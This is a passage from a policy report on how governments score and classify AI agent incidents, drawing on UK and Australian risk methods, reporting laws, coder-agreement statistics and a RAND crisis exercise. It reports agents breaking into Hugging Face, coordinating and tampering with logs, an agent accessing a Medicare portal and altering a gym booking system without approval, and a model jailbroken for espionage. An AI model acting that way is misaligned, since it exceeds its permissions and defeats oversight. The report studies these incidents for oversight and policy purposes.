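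2. It estimates the chance of that scenario over the next five years or, for malicious acts, over the next two, because malicious threats can change more quickly. The answer falls into one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or over 25%.
3. It judges the impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The overall score runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).
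4. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the estimates, and officials plot the two scores on a matrix.

Every risk needs a worst case because officials might otherwise compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others, according to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). For the electricity company, a reasonable worst case might be that the agent disconnects the control room during a winter storm, the engineers miss a failing line, and 300,000 homes lose power for two days. A scenario in which every power company's agent did this on the same night would probably be too extreme.

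Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, officials judge the likelihood of a malicious risk by weighing the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. The likelihood bands are logarithmic, so a risk in one band is about five times as likely as one in the band below. The top band starts at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are fairly unlikely. Officials also rate their confidence in each score and show the uncertainty as lines extending from the risk's point on the matrix.

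The way officials combine the seven impact scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. In the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences determine the overall score. Suppose an agent copies the names of a country's intelligence officers, which scores 4 for security and 0 for everything else. The overall score should be about 4. A simple average would be 0.6, which would rank the theft below a week of rail disruption.

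### Where AI fits in the British register

The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that does damage gradually over many years, and gives it no point of its own on the British matrix. Acute risks, by contrast, are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 chronic risks, including climate change and the impact of AI. Departments must then show how these worsen the acute risks that each department is responsible for. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch.

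In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

This arrangement makes sense because emergency planners prepare for consequences that many risks share. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whatever caused the blackout. But no department has to estimate how likely an agent is to cause the blackout, so the register is little help to an official deciding whether to restrict agents' permissions. Some agent incidents also look acute. The break-in by OpenAI's agents, which Hugging Face disclosed two days after the register came out, had a beginning, an end and an emergency response.

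If the government added an agent failure with no attacker to the matrix, it would use the five-year period for non-malicious risks in its estimate. But it uses two years for risks with attackers because the threat changes quickly, and that reason applies equally to agents.

### The Australian study of five AI threats

The AI Legislation Stress Test borrowed the British method because Australia has no national risk assessment. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, published the study in August 2025 and summarised it in a submission to the government, *Horizon 2* (2025). The study surveyed 64 experts in fields including AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. For each of five threats, the experts judged whether existing government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could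 be.

Two of the threats concern agents. In an unreliable agent action, the agent pursues the goal its user intended, but incompetently, for instance by inventing the results of a security test. In an unauthorised agent action, the agent competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. The example given was an agent that breaks into confidential databases while doing market research, which is close to what happened at the Medicare portal a year later.

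The other three are the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download; easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons; and loss of control, which here means that an AI system escapes human control, for example by copying itself. The experts did not rate hijacking as a threat, although the submission discusses prompt injection separately.

The table gives the share of experts who chose each answer. "Likely" means a chance of at least 55%.

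| Threat | Government measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely | Significant or worse harm if it occurs | Catastrophic harm if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | Not stated |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

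Moderate harm started at nine deaths or A$20 million, significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and severe harm at 201 deaths or A$2 billion. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

The experts generally expected unreliable agents to cause harm soon but disagreed about how much, and about half expected less than significant harm. They thought loss of control was much less likely. 54% expected a catastrophe if it happened, while about a quarter expected less than significant harm, a split that a median doesn't show. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article about the study, gives the group's estimates as 10–20% for loss of control and 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities, their top priority.

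The article compares loss of control with a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence, and the 2026 British register does put a pandemic in the 5–25% band with a catastrophic impact. However, the Australian experts' 10–20% is the likelihood of moderate or worse harm, and they estimated severity separately. The likelihood of a catastrophe must be lower, unless every loss of control that causes such harm is catastrophic. British officials avoid this problem by estimating the likelihood and impact of the same scenario.

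The period also affects the comparison. The study used five years for every threat, including those that involve malicious people. If the danger stays constant, a 45% chance over five years becomes

1 − (1 − 0.45)^(2/5) ≈ 21%

over the two years that British officials use for malicious acts. Access to dangerous capabilities would drop from the top likelihood band to the one below, without any expert changing their mind.

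The finding about regulators depends less on these estimates. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration covers AI in medical devices and its Civil Aviation Safety Authority covers AI in aircraft, but the researchers found nobody responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI, from which all five threats arise. Greg Sadler, the lead author, objects to leaving these risks to the businesses that use AI. He compares this to telling drivers to install their own airbags (Australians for AI Safety, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, 2025). Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI Act, so it has an interest in finding a regulatory gap, but the government could check whether the gap exists by asking each regulator what it covers.

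### A worked example

Suppose the electricity company's agent can fail in two ways. All the figures below are invented. The impact scores use the Australian cost levels, numbered from 1 (limited harm) to 5 (catastrophic harm), and the likelihood scores use the British bands.

| | Small failure | Large failure |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Agent disconnects the wrong segment and a crew repairs it | Agent's mistake contributes to a regional blackout |
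| Frequency over five years | 10 times | 2% chance of happening once |
| Cost each time | A$2 million | A$1 billion |
| Expected loss over five years | A$20 million | A$20 million |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 3 |
| Impact score | 1 | 3 |

The expected losses are equal, but multiplying the two scores, a common shortcut, gives 5 for the small failure and 9 for the large one. Adding them gives 6 for both. Addition works better here because the scales are logarithmic, so adding scores roughly corresponds to multiplying likelihood by loss.

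Neither calculation accounts for how often the small failure happens. The likelihood score measures the chance of at least one occurrence, and the impact score covers a single event. If the small failure happened 100 times instead of ten, the expected loss would rise to A$200 million, but both scores would stay the same.

Each square of the matrix also covers a wide range. The middle likelihood band runs from 1% to 5%, and the cost level for significant harm runs from A$200 million to A$2 billion. Two risks in the same square could therefore differ almost fiftyfold in expected loss.

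A government may still have good reasons to worry more about the blackout. The company can absorb ten repairs, while a blackout could overwhelm the emergency services and kill people who depend on medical equipment. Officials should state those reasons openly, because they don't follow from the arithmetic of the scores.

### What to measure besides money

Deaths and costs are the easiest consequences to compare across threats, but studies set very different thresholds for them. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts usually see the group's answers and can revise their own. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continue. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or a global collapse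 of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The threshold for deaths is a thousand times higher than in the Australian study.

Even "moderate" is ambiguous, because it is the second of five levels in the Australian study and the third of five in the British guide. Officials who combine such ratings should record the numbers each label stands for.

These thresholds also equate a death with very different financial losses. At the catastrophic level, one death is equivalent to a loss of A$20 million in the Australian study and US$100,000 in the larger study. A cyber attack that cost US$100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the larger study, on the same level as a million deaths.

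Other consequences need their own entries because money measures them badly:

- Duration can change the kind of response needed. The British guide warns that a water outage lasting weeks or months could overwhelm the standard response, and that officials might consider evacuating people.
- Reversibility separates damage that people can repair from damage that they can't. Engineers can reconnect a network segment, but the Taiwanese government can't recover the secrecy of its stolen personnel records.
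- Spread covers how many organisations, sectors or countries an incident reaches, including through cascades.
- Loss of state capacity is damage to a government's ability to do its job. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario in which a cyber attack on police systems compromises prosecutions and cuts officers off from intelligence. The worst effects last days, but some disruption could last months.

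If an agent quietly copied a defence ministry's war plans, the breach might score zero for deaths, duration and spread. It would still be severe, because the ministry could not make the plans secret again and might have to replace them.

### Legal thresholds in California and the EU

Lawmakers have to set a threshold of severity above which a company must report an incident. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires their developers to report a "critical safety incident". The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" and sets a much lower threshold of harm.

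| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Any death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; otherwise more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death, or serious harm to one person's health |
| Property | More than $1 billion in a single incident | Serious harm, with no figure; also covers the environment |
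| Critical infrastructure | No separate test | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management or operation |
| Fundamental rights | No test | Breach of EU obligations that protect them |
| Conduct before any harm | Model deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No test |

The Californian thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion come from the law's definition of catastrophic risk. They apply only if the model also gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyber attack or an act resembling a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The test for deception excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to bring it out.

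Neither law would clearly require a report about the night the electricity company lost contact with its substations. Nobody died, and the cost was far below $1 billion. The disruption was arguably serious, but it wasn't irreversible, because the engineers restored the connection by hand. A national security agency would still want to know about it, since the same agent might be running at other companies.

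The attack on Hugging Face is harder to grade because nobody reported an injury. A duty to report under SB 53 would therefore probably depend on the test for deception. Some agents tried to tamper with logs, but OpenAI would also have to conclude that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported the attack to the European Commission's AI Office, and recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. But companies can report more than the law requires, so the disclosure doesn't establish that the attack was a serious incident under the EU definition.

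The EU also grades incidents involving high-risk systems by how quickly providers must report them. Providers have up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The shortest deadline therefore applies to the incident most likely to spread, even if nobody has died.

California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, so, like the matrix, it misses large losses spread across many small incidents. If agents defrauded a million people of $2,000 each in separate incidents, the losses would total $2 billion, but no incident would come near the threshold. A government that wants to track such losses has to add up the small incidents itself.

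### RAND's five national security problems

Some consequences don't resemble incidents at all. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee how artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could change a country's strategic position. Jim Mitre works at RAND, an American policy research organisation. His five problems are:

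- A country might suddenly acquire a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that its first strike would be decisive.
- AGI might shift the balance of power more gradually as armed forces adopt it. It could, for example, favour forces that hide over forces that search for them.
- AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to non-experts, step by step, how to develop dangerous weapons.
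- An AGI might become so autonomous that governments have to treat it as an independent actor in world affairs.
- The race to build AGI might itself make countries less stable and provoke a conflict that they meant to deter.

A risk matrix is poorly suited to grading wonder weapons and gradual shifts in power. A rival's wonder weapon does no damage until it is used, so a count of deaths or dollars would stay at zero while the rival gained the power to dictate terms. The British impact dimensions include security and international order, but officials would still have to describe a specific event, and a gradual shift in power has no obvious date.

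The list is less useful for sorting incidents. Its categories partly repeat the classification by mechanism, since the malicious mentor is a form of misuse and the race between states is a structural risk. Mitre also gives no likelihoods or thresholds for them. The attack on Hugging Face resembles the fourth problem, in which Mitre imagined an AGI that could "break out of the box" and act across cyberspace, but the agents' developer could switch them off, so they were hardly independent actors. An official could use Mitre's categories in an incident record to note what a more capable agent might have done, separately from the harm that occurred.

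Mitre also told the senators that the government should plan for contingencies such as loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead. Such planning doesn't require agreement on how likely these events are.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Critics can fairly object that probabilities for new threats are guesses. Officials can estimate the probability of a flood from long records, but nobody has a record of agents blacking out a region. The impact estimates may be no better, since the Australian experts disagreed about loss of control. Scoring these opinions from 1 to 5 can make them look like measurements.

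Defenders of the method can reply that ranking needs only rough bands. An official who guesses a likelihood of 2.2% can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and still choose the right band, 1–5%. But that margin may not be enough. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the British government puts the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges cover nine of the matrix's 25 squares, even though planners could learn from a global IT outage in July 2024. A new threat from agents could easily be as uncertain, and officials can't rank two threats whose ranges overlap that much.

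The reply is stronger when the impact would be extreme under any estimate. If the Australian experts overestimated the likelihood of loss of control by a factor of 25, the true figure would be 0.4–0.8% rather than 10–20%, which is two bands lower. If the impact were still catastrophic, a government would have reason to plan for it, just as the British government plans for a national power outage that it considers unlikely. But the same error could matter a great deal for a budget, because a safeguard that seemed to prevent A$50 million of expected loss would prevent only A$2 million.

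Officials can replace guesses about frequent failures with counts fairly soon, because power companies can record how long an agent is in use and each time it disconnects the wrong segment. Rare failures will remain uncertain for longer, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, based on a review of the British method, recommends exploring that uncertainty with scenarios. Planners could vary the season of the blackout, its length and the number of companies affected to see which conditions make the emergency plan fail. They would learn which safeguards to strengthen without first having to settle on a probability.

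## Do different schemes classify the same incident alike?

Counts of agent incidents are useful to a government only if everyone counting them puts the same event in the same category. Two offices may classify an event differently because they use different schemes or because their staff interpret the same scheme differently.

To test whether the choice of scheme matters, this section applies four schemes to four incidents described earlier. Three of the schemes have already been introduced: the Homeland Security division, the Five Eyes categories and the four mechanisms (misuse, hijacking, agent failure and structural risk). The fourth comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which needs a fuller introduction.

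### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and several other organisations built the repository from existing lists of AI risks. According to *The AI risk repository*, their searches found 17,288 documents. They screened the titles and abstracts of 7,945, using software that learned which ones were likely to be relevant, then read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts later suggested more, and the team accepted 31 of them. The resulting 74 documents describe 1,725 risks.

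The team gives each risk one answer each for entity, intent and timing. It counts a risk as intentional if it comes from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The "Other" option for entity includes risks that arise from people and AI systems interacting. The team chose "Other" for 21% of the risks it coded, compared with 42% for AI and 38% for humans.

A separate scheme sorts the risks by effect into seven domains, such as misinformation, and a risk may belong to more than one.

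The percentages show what people have written about, not what has happened. The team also sorted descriptions of possible risks, so officials who apply its categories to incidents are using them for a slightly different purpose.

### Four incidents under four schemes

The placements below are the author's own and don't come from the agencies or researchers who wrote the schemes.

| Incident | Homeland Security | Five Eyes | MIT: entity, intent, timing | Mechanism |
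|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's espionage campaign with Claude Code | Attacks using AI | No clear category | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Misuse |
| Attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing | Failures in AI design and implementation | Behaviour, with several others possible | AI, unintentional, pre-deployment | Agent failure |
| Access to the Medicare portal by OpenAI's research agent | Failures in AI design and implementation | Behaviour | AI, unintentional, Other | Agent failure |
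| AI-assisted intrusion at the Mexican water utility | Attacks using AI | No clear category | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Misuse |

The Five Eyes column has two gaps because the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) largely leaves out attackers' own agents. An official could still put GTG-1002 under behaviour risks, which include jailbreaks, because the attackers deceived Claude into helping them. That would treat Anthropic as the organisation at risk and ignore the organisations the group attacked.

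The guidance has too many suitable categories for the Hugging Face attack. The agents looked for loopholes (behaviour), OpenAI hadn't isolated them properly (design and configuration), they passed plans to one another (structural), and some tried to tamper with logs (accountability). Behaviour seems the best single choice because the other weaknesses would have done little harm if the agents had kept to their task.

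There is a precedent for placing the Medicare case under behaviour risks. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to the goal misalignment and unintended behaviour described in its guidance, both of which come under behaviour risks. The Medicare agent was also given an ordinary request and pursued it in a way its user hadn't approved.

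The Homeland Security categories are narrower than the table suggests. GAO reproduces the definitions that CISA issued in December 2023, and all three concern critical infrastructure. The water utility clearly qualifies, but a company that hosts AI models may not, and it is unclear whether an American list of sectors covers an Australian statistics portal. An official who applied the definitions strictly might exclude both of OpenAI's cases.

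An incident's classification also depends on when it is recorded. Until OpenAI identified its own agents, an official could reasonably have recorded the Hugging Face break-in as an attack using AI. Afterwards, a failure of design or implementation was the better category. Two offices that filed the case a week apart could therefore have conflicting records even if both followed the definitions.

Intent is the hardest of the MIT categories to assign, because the short definition doesn't specify whose expectations count. OpenAI didn't expect its agents to attack Hugging Face, which makes the outcome unintentional, but the agents broke in as a step towards their goal, which could make it intentional. The table uses OpenAI's expectations because officials can establish those more easily. The entity is also debatable, since an official who mainly blamed OpenAI's poor precautions could choose "Human",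 and one who blamed the company and its agents equally could choose "Other".

The timing categories work best for a product that a developer finishes and then releases. "Pre-deployment" fits the Hugging Face case because the agents were taking a test, though they were already acting on the live internet. If any of the models had already been on sale, "Other" would be more accurate. The Medicare agent was doing research inside OpenAI, which counts as deployment only if the term includes internal use.

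Even when the schemes agree, they can lose important information. All four treat GTG-1002 and the water utility case alike, although an agent did most of the work in GTG-1002 and a person directed every stage of the water utility case. The MIT categories also can't separate misuse from hijacking. The Five Eyes procurement scenario, in which an attacker exploits a company's agent to approve payments, would again be coded as human, intentional and post-deployment. Officials therefore can't work out the mechanism from an MIT code without going back to the facts of each case.

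### Measuring agreement between coders

Two officials may disagree even when they use the same scheme. Researchers test for this by asking two people to code the same cases separately. The percentage on which they agree is a flattering measure, because people who assigned categories at random would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. *AiCEF* (2022), which describes a system for generating cyber security exercises, uses the standard formula:

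κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In an invented example, two officials sort 20 agent incidents into the four mechanisms and agree on 14, so the observed agreement is 0.70. Each official labels eight incidents as misuse, six as agent failure, four as hijacking and two as structural risk. If they had assigned those labels at random, the probability of choosing the same one for a given incident would be

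0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

Kappa is then

(0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.57

The officials achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is "moderate" on a widely used scale. With only 20 incidents, the result is very uncertain. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.86.

Chance agreement is higher when one category dominates. Suppose each official labels 18 of the 20 incidents as misuse, and their labels match on 18 of the 20. Their raw agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. Kappa can still be high when one category dominates if coders rarely disagree. For *AiCEF*, two people labelled 24,594 terms in texts about cyber incidents and marked most of them as irrelevant. They agreed on 99.6% of the terms, for a kappa of 0.98.

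### Published figures for AI incidents

Coders can agree closely when the categories describe concrete technical causes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) analyses 156 incidents at services that run AI models for users. Two people tested draft labelling rules on about a fifth of the incidents, resolved their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each, choosing among four root causes, such as infrastructure failures and operational failures. When the team relabelled a sample of 31 incidents, about 90% of the labels matched, with a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00).

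High average agreement between coders can hide a poorly defined category. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. Its two coders averaged 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, but scored only 0.43 for the category of AI recruitment. One coder had put dismissals decided by AI under recruitment, while the other thought they belonged under supervision. Outsiders would probably have agreed less, because the research team developed the categories and met regularly to discuss them.

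Coders seem to find it harder to agree on how a system failed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children and measures agreement on a random sample of 150. Alpha for the failure-mode codes was below 0.80, the conventional minimum, so the study treats any finding that depends on them as provisional. The coders later resolved their disagreements through discussion, but the study rightly reports the figures from before then, because discussion can produce full agreement even when the definitions are poor.

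That result is a warning for any typology based on mechanism, because mechanism is close to failure mode. No one appears to have published a measure of how consistently people classify incidents involving AI agents. *The AI risk repository* acknowledges that it hasn't formally tested whether independent users can apply its categories reliably, and the four mechanisms are untested too. If a national register showed 22 hijackings and 18 agent failures, officials couldn't safely conclude that hijacking was more common, because reclassifying a few disputed cases could reverse the order.

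### A complete mapping that missed something

Reliable coding is of limited use if the scheme has no category for the most important feature of a case. Cyber security analysts often classify attacks with ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, and the techniques for achieving them.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) applied ATT&CK to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to the catalogue. All 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

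Yet ATT&CK had no category for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous actors, such as letting an agent run an attack from start to finish, change plans as it went or act with no human involvement. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the actor's threat profile, the AI model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more, so an analyst who counted techniques would not have picked it out as exceptional.

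MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, which records GTG-1002's campaign technique by technique, shows the same limitation. In one entry, the attackers use Claude Code to search database tables for high-privilege accounts. MITRE codes this as T1087, account discovery, which also applies when a person does the searching. A comment mentions Claude Code, but a count of technique codes would not show its use.

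The complete fit is less surprising given that the analysts extracted techniques from their summaries in order to map them to ATT&CK, so they were already looking for the kind of thing it contains. Anthropic's own risk score rises with the model's contribution to the harm, so actors who hand more work to an agent will tend to score higher. The argument about orchestration also relies heavily on one campaign. Individual techniques did provide some information about risk. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others in a network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

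Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to add categories for autonomous behaviour that apply across techniques, and they report that Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE. Separate entries for autonomy would meet the same need in a government typology, and GTG-1002 would still count as misuse.

### How other frameworks cover agents

Many general frameworks for AI risk barely cover agents. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, compare 18 frameworks with the taxonomy of Eticas, an AI auditing firm. The taxonomy has ten categories and 70 active subcategories. One of the categories is agentic AI, which covers autonomous actions, the use of tools and problems among groups of agents. The comparison records the best match that each framework offers to any part of a category:

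| Match with agentic AI | Number | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 5 | AIUC-1, the Cloud Security Alliance's agentic profile, OWASP's agentic list, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, AIR 2024 |
| Weaker | 2 | EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| None | 11 | Includes the OECD principles, the ISO 42001 management standard and the MIT repository |

Bias, privacy and security each have close matches in at least ten of the 18. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say the difference arose because governments and standards bodies take years to agree on rules, whereas companies began deploying agents widely within about 18 months.

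The exact count is questionable. The paper's discussion lists only four frameworks with direct coverage and omits AIR 2024, which its table marks as a close match. The blank for the MIT repository also looks too strict, because one of the repository's 24 subdomains is multi-agent risks, including cascading failures. Still, only 7% of the documents behind the repository mention such risks, which supports the broader finding. Eticas's own auditors did the matching by hand, and the firm sells audits, so it benefits from showing that existing frameworks are incomplete.

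*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scores 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to agentic systems. The highest-scoring framework, from OWASP, offers at least moderate guidance on 126 of the threats (65.3%), but direct and specific guidance on only 28. NIST's general framework reaches 48.7%, mostly because advice written for other AI systems can still help with agents.

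Galdon Clavell and colleagues' more basic complaint is that most existing taxonomies list risks without showing how to test for them. They demonstrate an alternative using published results on whether a version of GPT-4 reveals email addresses. It revealed none when the prompt contained no example of a leak, 51% with one example and 84% with three. Fixed thresholds convert these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5, and the worst severity sets the grade at E, the lowest.

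Explicit thresholds could reduce the disagreements that kappa measures, because two auditors with the same test results would have to assign the same grade. But Eticas reports running the full procedure only on parts of its privacy and bias categories. Incidents are also harder to grade than tests, because officials can't repeat the Hugging Face attack under controlled conditions to fill in a missing fact.

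### Which incidents become known

Most of what officials know about agent incidents comes from the companies and testers that disclosed them. Anthropic described GTG-1002, OpenAI reported the Medicare access, and the explanation of the Hugging Face attack depends heavily on OpenAI's records. The details of the water utility case come from a security company that examined the attacker's files. All four cases involve models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which may partly reflect how hard other developers have looked for incidents and how much they publish.

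Selection affects large datasets as well. Guru and colleagues included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and banned and that had enough detail to map. Attackers who ran an open model on their own computers couldn't appear. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

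Risk rankings based on incident records may also differ from expert rankings. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares the two using a weighted form of kappa, which penalises large differences in rank more than small ones. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Three of the 20 risks couldn't be measured from the incident data. The experts may have misjudged the risks, or the incidents that worry them may seldom reach the records, but the comparison can't show which.

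Biased disclosure can distort priorities even when coders agree perfectly. If a year had 60 hijackings and 60 agent failures, but victims reported half of the hijackings and companies disclosed only one failure in ten, the national register would contain 30 hijackings and six failures. Officials would wrongly think hijacking was five times as common.

Ordinary failures may be especially easy to miss. The gym-booking case reached the Australian Signals Directorate through a news report, and few people would think to tell a security agency that an agent had removed them from a waiting list. None of the four incidents in the comparison is a hijacking or a structural risk. That doesn't show that either is rare, but it means the comparison provides little evidence about the boundary between hijacking and agent failure, where officials may find it hardest to agree.

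## What makes a typology usable in government?

Officials in a crisis have to choose a response before they know most of the facts, whereas people who code incidents for research can settle their disagreements with the facts in front of them.

### An attack with no known culprit

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour crisis exercise that RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. Fifty participants, in groups of 11 to 14, played the senior officials who advise an American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Seventeen participants were current or former government principals or staff, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last group consisted entirely of government people.

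In the first turn, participants learned that a huge cyber attack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told the participants who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents' motives were still unknown.

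Every group debated who was behind the attack, because the answer determined what they wanted to do.

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Essential partner |

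The president couldn't do all of this at once, because a rapid mobilisation against China would make it very hard to ask China for close cooperation the same week. Participants therefore wanted a fast way to find out who owned an agent and whether an attack was deliberate or accidental.

They also asked whether further attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses. They asked which systems they could shut down without shutting down everything. To decide which infrastructure to unplug, they started from the Homeland Security list of critical sectors, but categories like "energy" were too broad to be much help, and they needed more detail about what was most at risk.

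Some measures, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses, made sense whoever was responsible. Participants would have strengthened the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolated data centres that might be compromised, and prepared to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The exercise shows what informed people ask for under pressure, not how a real government would behave. RAND built the scenario around loss of control, and its own analysts picked the main themes from their notes.

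### Early and late facts

At the start, participants knew the attack's effects and targets, and that other countries had reported similar attacks. They learned the actor and the cause only a week later, and they never learned the intent. Information often arrives in a similar order in real incidents, although officials may also see early on how fast the harm is spreading.

| Fact | When officials usually learn it | What it helps them decide |
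|---|---|---|
| Effect | First hours | Whom to help first |
| Target | First hours | Whom to warn, and which sector agency to involve |
| Speed and spread | First hours | How urgently to isolate systems |
| Actor | Days to months | Arrests, sanctions or diplomacy |
| Intent | Days to months, or never | Prosecution |
| Cause | Days to months | What to repair, and who else needs the repair |

Hugging Face, for example, could describe the break-in to its systems five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

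Some facts about an incident are slow to arrive, for technical and commercial reasons. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, points out that it is hard to work out the cause of an AI system's behaviour from what an observer can see. An AI system may also behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators can't always reproduce an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records, so the victim may not have the evidence. Participants at a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop wanted contracts to guarantee access to such evidence, which gives officials another reason to use the precise terms that CSIS recommends for procurement.

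Even the early facts can arrive late if nobody notices the event. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga says that a fabricated tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The "first hours" therefore begin when somebody notices the event. A spy's agent that copies files without disrupting anything may leave no early effect to record.

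### Why a scheme that starts from intent stalls

If an incident form assigned cases to agencies based on whether the harm was deliberate, an official would have to settle that question first. On the night the electricity company could no longer monitor its substations, nobody could have known the answer. The official would have had to guess or leave the case unassigned, even though engineers at other companies might have needed a warning within hours.

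Intent can remain hard to prove long after investigators know what happened. In Boston 25 News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, some legal experts say that criminal cases over the AI companies' escaped agents would face an extremely high burden, because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to break into other networks. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create such models to commit crimes. That is a reasonable way to use the FBI's limited resources, but criminal intent would be a poor test for whether the government records a case, since most of the known agent failures would be left out of the register.

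A new federal definition has a milder form of the same difficulty. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced agents. The practices introduce the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the term covers significant uninstructed agent actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes an agent that obeys an adversary's hidden instruction.

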